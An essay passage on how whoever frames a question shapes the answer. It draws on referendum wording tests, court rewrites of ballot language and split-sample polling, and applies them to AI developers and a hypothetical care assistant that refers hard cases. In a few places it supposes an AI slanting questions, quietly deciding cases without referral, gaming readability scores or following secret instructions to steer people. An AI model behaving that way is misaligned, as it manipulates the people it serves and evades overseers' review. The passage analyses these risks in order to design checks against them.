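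The companies have also published material that helps their critics. OpenAI released the data from its survey, and Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria alongside the shorter one, so other researchers can combine the answers differently. The developers themselves reported most of the limitations discussed here. Anthropic also published the unflattering finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in its survey and far below the 43% for independent experts.

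But releasing data helps outsiders check some stages more than others. They can test whether a different scoring rule would change which criteria rank highest. No one can tell from the data how people would have answered a prompt that OpenAI never used, or how Anthropic's interviewees would have described their hopes if Claude had asked about their fears first. Disclosing a limitation does not remove it either, particularly when readers see only the headline figure.

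The developers' best argument is that they know things respondents do not. A person ranking one reply about politics cannot see what would happen if millions of people received similar replies, or whether a model can reliably tell a curious user from someone planning a propaganda campaign. Some relevant facts are also confidential. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually deliberate with information that companies and governments cannot share with the public, although their experiment did not test this.

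Such knowledge justifies checking the public's answers before acting on them, but it is not by itself a reason to decide without the public, because weighing the freedom to discuss politics against the risk of manipulation is also a value question. If the facts are not secret, the company can explain them and ask again. OpenAI concedes that to find out whether people really support a change to the Spec, it would have to ask them directly about the change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

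## Procedures that limit the power of whoever asks

A company that goes back to the public with a clearer question still writes that question, which gives it some power over the answer. Some procedures limit parts of that power, such as voting rules that resist clones and training designs that remove an AI system's stake in the answer. Others bring in someone else, who may test the wording, argue the other side, rewrite the question or check the cases that never reached a panel.

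### Independent tests of wording

In the UK, the Electoral Commission, an independent body that reports to Parliament, checks the wording of referendum questions. The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires it to publish its views on the "intelligibility" of any question in a referendum bill. The Commission takes this to cover bias as well as clarity. Under the guidelines it issued in 2009, a question should be easy to understand, to the point and unambiguous, and should not mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer.

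The Electoral Commission's *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010) describes one of these tests. Members of the public answered the draft question as if they were voting, marked the words they found difficult, explained what they thought it meant and suggested improvements. The Commission also consulted political parties, campaigners and plain-language experts. The draft mentioned "devolved areas", which some people took to mean deprived or developing areas. A few who had understood the issue beforehand began to doubt themselves after reading the question. Some people objected to "Do you agree", which they read as "Do you agree with me?"

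The Commission repeated this kind of test for later referendums. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* summarises interviews and focus groups with 265 people in late 2012. Streeter (2013) told Parliament about the Commission's assessment of a question on the European Union, and the Electoral Commission (2015) assessed the question that replaced it.

| Proposed question | Main problem | Recommended question |
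|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country? | "Do you agree" seemed to favour "yes" | Should Scotland be an independent country? |
| Do you think that the UK should be a member of the EU? (2013) | Voters might not realise that the UK was already a member | Either of two versions with the word "remain" |
| Should the UK remain a member of the EU? (2015) | It named only one option, and "yes" meant no change | Should the UK remain a member of the EU or leave the EU? |

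Interviews like these are good at finding misunderstandings the drafters did not foresee, but less good at measuring how much a wording changes votes. The Scottish participants thought "Do you agree" would sway only people very undecided or easily led. The Commission judged that the 2015 question was not significantly leading, and worried mainly that people who perceived a bias might not accept the result.

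Polls from 2015 suggest a larger effect. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* describes two in which separate groups saw different wordings. The polling company ICM found an 18-point lead for staying in the EU with a yes/no question, but only a 10-point lead when the answers were similar to "remain" and "leave". ComRes found leads of 27 and 18 points respectively. If each group had about 500 people, the difference between two leads would have a standard error of about six points, so neither poll proves much alone, though the two together are more convincing.

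Leave won the 2016 referendum by 3.8 points, but this doesn't show that the new wording decided the result. The polls recorded people's reactions a year earlier, before a long campaign that gave them many other reasons to choose a side.

Testing a question's wording does not limit the asker's other powers. The Commission may suggest changes to a question's language and structure, but not to its substance. In 2012 the British and Scottish governments agreed on a single question about independence, which kept greater self-government within the UK off the ballot, and no wording test could have restored that option. The Commission's advice is also not binding, and the Commission can run out of time to test its own suggestions. It had not tested parts of the Welsh question that it recommended in 2010.

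Governments may also want to skip the test. The Scottish Parliament's *Stage 1 report on the Referendums (Scotland) Bill* (2019) records a dispute over whether ministers could reuse the 2014 independence question without testing it again. The minister in charge argued that the question had been used in more than 200 opinion polls and that people knew it well. The Commission replied that the context might have changed, and that nobody would know without a new test. The committee thought the evidence favoured the Commission. Scottish law now exempts a question from testing if the Commission has assessed or recommended it during the same parliamentary session. The parliament can vote to extend the exemption to questions from the previous session.

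Some American courts can order officials to change ballot language. Hancock (2026) reports in *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* that Missouri judges have increasingly found that official summaries do not tell voters what a measure would do, and that Republicans accuse the judges of overstepping. In September 2026, Idaho's highest court unanimously ordered new statements for an abortion initiative because the old ones did not clearly explain what a yes or no vote would mean, according to McCandless in *Idaho Supreme Court rejects abortion initiative ballot language*.

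A court's power over ballot descriptions depends on the legal standard it applies. In August 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court rejected lawmakers' explanation of a school-voucher initiative because it was argumentative (Riley and Fischer (2026), in *AZ court voids vouchers ballot explanation; signature validity still being weighed*). Days later, over a dissent, the court upheld an official's description of proposed election-law changes because the description was not false or misleading (Fischer (2026), in *Court OKs ballot description of proposed AZ election law changes*). If a court acts only against misleading text, an official can still choose the more favourable of two accurate descriptions.

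An automatic check, such as a readability score, would be cheaper than a commission or a court. But the Center for Civic Design's *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* advises against legal limits based on readability scores, because its researchers found they could improve a question's score without making it clearer. An AI system rewarded for good readability scores could learn to do the same.

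### Trying two wordings on separate groups

A split-sample test, which gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups, can measure how much the wording changes people's answers, which interviews can't. Suppose 800 people read the file on the sick man, which states that he wants the assistant to tell nobody. 400 answer "Should the assistant tell his doctor?" and 62% say yes. The other 400 answer "Should the assistant tell his doctor without his permission?" and 48% say yes.

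The gap is 14 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one such test to another, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 400 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 400) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 21 points. If the wordings had the same effect, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Both groups read the same file, so the difference comes from the wording.

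The company should report both figures, whatever it does next. Their average is 55%, a modest majority, but it depends on which two wordings the company happened to try. A different pair might average 45%.

Rewording makes sense if the company can find a fault in one version. Interviews might show that people read "without his permission" as meaning that the call would be illegal. The company should then correct the misunderstanding and test the new version on new people. It should not keep rewording until it gets an answer it likes. If it tried ten wordings that all had the same effect, each on 400 people, the highest and lowest results would typically differ by about eight percentage points by chance alone.

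If neither version has a fault, the company should treat the question as unsettled, because the majority depends on a choice of words that nobody can justify. It could let a panel discuss the case using both wordings, or ask a more specific question. An equally large gap, between 74% and 60%, would not make the question unsettled, because a majority would support disclosure under either wording.

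A questioner can abuse this rule too. When a question is unsettled, the default outcome usually stays in place, so someone who likes the default could propose an absurdly slanted wording to produce a gap. The company needs to fix the wordings and the rule for interpreting them before it sees any answers, preferably with the agreement of people on both sides.

Opponents can also write their own versions of a question. *How polls about Brexit set traps for the unwary* (Kellner, 2026) describes two polls on food standards, one for a campaign against Brexit and one for a campaign in favour of it. The wording differed but the answers were similar, which suggests that most people really do favour common standards with the EU. Support for rejoining the EU, by contrast, was 53% in a poll with two options and 36% in a poll with four. These were separate polls, not a split sample, so differences in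 timing or method may explain part of that gap.

A panel of seven is far too small to split, so the company would have to test the wording on other people first. In an evenly split population, the corrected average framing effect in the 2021 analysis by McDonald and colleagues would produce about 46% support under one wording and 54% under the other. A test with 400 people per wording would detect that eight-point gap only about three times in five, and detecting it four times in five would take roughly 600 per wording. A test that finds no clear difference is therefore weak evidence that the wording is harmless, and it doesn't measure the effect of options or facts that both versions leave out.

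### Giving deciders both sides

A questioner could let people on each side present the case in their own way instead of looking for one neutral wording. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault argued for this in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). Earlier experiments had usually shown people one frame at a time, although people following a political debate normally hear more than one. In Sniderman and Theriault's survey experiments, a single frame moved opinions on issues such as whether to allow a rally by an extremist group. When people heard both the free speech frame and the public safety frame, their answers followed their own general principles more closely.

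Competition seems to help with equivalent wordings as well. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), James Druckman gave some people a problem in one wording and then restated it in the opposite terms. Framing effects largely disappeared, and discussion in groups whose members had seen different frames also reduced them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later found that asking philosophers to think of other descriptions did not help, perhaps because the philosophers had to come up with these on their own, whereas Druckman supplied them.

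Opposing frames cancel out only if they are about equally strong. Dennis Chong and Druckman tested this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first had people rate arguments for and against a plan to limit urban growth, then showed different combinations to other participants. When two strong frames opposed each other, opinions ended up in between. When a strong frame opposed a weak one, opinions moved toward the strong frame, even if participants read the weak one more often. A weak argument sometimes pushed people toward the opposite view. Strength in these experiments meant how persuasive people found a frame, and a frame can be persuasive without being well reasoned.

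The timing of opposing arguments also affects which one people accept. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. Many people followed the message they had read most recently, while others had formed a firm opinion when they read the first message and kept it. A care panel should therefore read both arguments in the same sitting, with half the members reading the argument for secrecy first.

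The organiser still chooses who speaks for each side, and can give one side a poor advocate. The organiser also decides how many sides there are. If one advocate argues for calling the doctor and another for silence, nobody might propose anything in between. And if the facts overwhelmingly favour one answer, equal time can make the question look more open than it is.

### Letting deciders redraw the question

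Deciders can also protect themselves by changing the question, if they have the power to do so. The Court of Justice of the European Union has used this power for decades. When a national court is unsure what EU law means, it can pause a case and send the Court a question. The Court interprets the law, and the national court then decides the case.

The Court doesn't have to answer the question as the national judge wrote it. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), a Milan judge asked whether an Italian law was compatible with the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. The Court had no authority to rule on the validity of Italian law, so it extracted the questions about the treaty and answered those. It now often restates questions to make its answer more useful, and it sometimes brings in rules the national judge didn't mention. If the care panel had this power, it could answer "What should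 the assistant do first?" instead of "Should the assistant betray the man's trust?"

The national court keeps some control because it supplies the facts of the case. It also decides whether to ask, a power that EU law limits separately. National courts whose decisions cannot be appealed must normally refer unresolved questions, and since 2021 they have had to give reasons when they rely on an exception. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that France had broken EU law because its highest administrative court had failed to refer a question. A care assistant could have a similar duty to give reasons whenever it decides a doubtful case without asking.

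Rewriting a question also gives power to whoever rewrites it. Judges who dislike the likely answer can substitute a narrower question and leave the difficult part unanswered. On the care panel, the member who proposes new wording has the same opportunities to slant it as the original questioner. The panel can reduce this risk by keeping the original question in the record and explaining the change, so that others can judge whether the panel has avoided the original question.

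Redrawing questions does not help when nobody raises the subject. In East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking region, residents also choose the subjects, through a permanent citizens' council that the regional parliament created in 2019. The organisers draw its 24 members by lot from people who have served on earlier citizens' assemblies, and members serve for 18 months. Politicians and any group of at least 100 residents can suggest subjects, but the council chooses among them and convenes separate assemblies, also drawn by lot, to discuss those it picks.

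The parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal, but it does not have to adopt them, so residents have more control over the agenda than over the final decision. East Belgium shows that a standing council of ordinary residents can set an agenda. But nobody has compared its choices with what politicians would have chosen for the same assemblies, so it is not clear how much difference the council makes. The council also depends on staff to organise its work, and it can only take up matters within the region's powers.

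A council of users could decide which kinds of cases the care assistant has to refer to a person. But its members would first need to know what the assistant does without asking.

### Checking an AI system that asks

A public log of referrals would help outsiders look for one-sided patterns in what the assistant asked. For each referral, the log could record the existing rule, the exact question, the options, who is answering, the result and the instruction that followed. The company should fill in everything except the result and the instruction before the answer arrives, so that nobody can reword the question afterwards.

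A log of referrals does not include the cases that the assistant settled by itself. To check those, the company needs reviewers to examine a random sample of them. If the assistant wrongly treated 1% of them as routine, the reviewers would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, because the chance of finding none is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Detecting a bias takes longer. Suppose the reviewers find 20 mistakes, and in 16 of them the assistant disclosed something without asking. If mistakes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But at an error rate of 1%, the reviewers would have to read around 2,000 cases to find 20 mistakes. They could find mistakes sooner by concentrating on cases the assistant was unsure about. This would miss mistakes it made confidently, so part of the sample should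 remain random. The reviewers should also allow for how often each kind of case arises, since an assistant that handles mostly requests for disclosure will make most of its mistakes on those requests.

Reviewers who read only the assistant's summary may repeat its errors, so they need the original conversation. But the man asked the care assistant to tell nobody, so a review meant to protect people like him would show his secret to a stranger. The company could remove names and ask users for consent in advance, but if people with the most to hide refused, the sample would no longer be random.

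An assistant's power can be limited by having it report only the facts while someone else drafts the question and options, without knowing which answer would earn the assistant a higher score. The assistant could still slant the facts, so whoever drafts the question should be able to read the original conversation or question the man directly. If the drafter is another AI model with similar training, it may also have the same blind spots.

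Many organisations are not ready to run such checks. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that public bodies routinely give up or fail to use their rights to audit the AI systems they buy. Private firms then decide whose views to highlight and how to frame trade-offs. Weinberg recommends independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve minority views, and records of how organisers weighted or discarded contributions. A participant could also check how the system classified their answer, which requires much less expertise than a full audit.

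### Using AI models to test wording

Testing questions on AI models would be much faster than recruiting hundreds of people, but models are sensitive to framing too. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas while trying to keep the facts the same. On average, the new framing changed 28.6% of the models' decisions. Rewriting a scenario to bring out different values had the largest effect, changing between 36% and 47% of decisions, depending on the model.

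The main results come from three small models that are now far behind the best, although the researchers report the same patterns in larger and commercial ones. Much of the change was general instability, since plain paraphrases changed about 18% of decisions on average. The researchers deliberately framed each dilemma against the model's original choice, so random rewording would probably have changed fewer answers. Some of the rewriting also arguably changed the facts, as when "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate".

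Even so, a model is an unreliable substitute for people in a wording test, because it may change its answer when people would not, or keep the same answer when a phrase would sway them. Hwang and colleagues did not solve this problem with simple changes to the prompt. A company could use models to find ambiguous phrases and suggest alternatives, then test the best candidates on people. If models ever predicted people's reactions accurately, a questioner could also use them to find the most effective slant.

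### Developers' written rules

Developers also tell their models not to manipulate people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude instructs the model to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and accurate and relevant emotional appeals. It treats selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception, even when every statement is true. It also considers it a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out.

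The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Examples of steering included psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents prohibited many of the same methods, but OpenAI's rule focused on whether the assistant had an agenda, while Anthropic's focused more on the means of influence.

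The difference matters if training has made the care assistant favour disclosure without giving it any goal of its own. A slanted question would then fit Anthropic's description of deceptive framing more clearly than OpenAI's description of pursuing an agenda. But Anthropic's warning sign would probably not help, since a model unaware of its own slant would have no reason for discomfort. The sign would work better against an assistant with secret instructions to push people in one direction, like the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment.

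Both rules mainly concern what a model tells people during a conversation. If the model files a case as routine and never mentions it, there may be no misleading statement to find. Establishing whether a model follows a written rule also takes tests and reviews. Such rules still help reviewers by giving them a published standard to apply.

### Who chooses the reviewers

Each of these procedures creates new choices for someone to make. Someone has to appoint the wording testers, pick the advocates, organise the citizens' lottery and hire the people who review unreferred cases. If the company does all of this and can dismiss anyone who causes trouble, it may keep as much power as it had before while its process looks fairer. Adding a committee to supervise the reviewers doesn't solve this, because someone has to appoint the committee too.

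A check can work without a perfectly neutral reviewer at the top, as long as the people involved have different interests and none of them controls every stage. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a slanted question. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if they have the same training and employer, they may make the same mistakes, and the chance could stay close to 30%. A second reviewer with a different background may therefore help more than several who resemble the first.

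The company can also give up some of the choices. It can draw reviewers by lot, let groups that disagree about disclosure each nominate one, and fix their terms so that it can't remove them after an unwelcome finding. It can settle the rules before anyone knows which side they will favour in a particular case. If the reviewers publish their reasons and let outsiders recheck a sample of their work, people the company did not choose can challenge them. Somebody still designs the lottery and decides which groups may nominate, but those choices are easier to see than the wording of thousands of questions.

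Every further check also takes time. The Electoral Commission needs about 12 weeks to test a referendum question, and the man may be too ill to wait that long. So the company would have to test standard forms in advance, let the assistant use one immediately and have reviewers examine the referral later. If the reviewers found the form slanted, they could correct it for the next patient, but by then the man's doctor might already know his secret.
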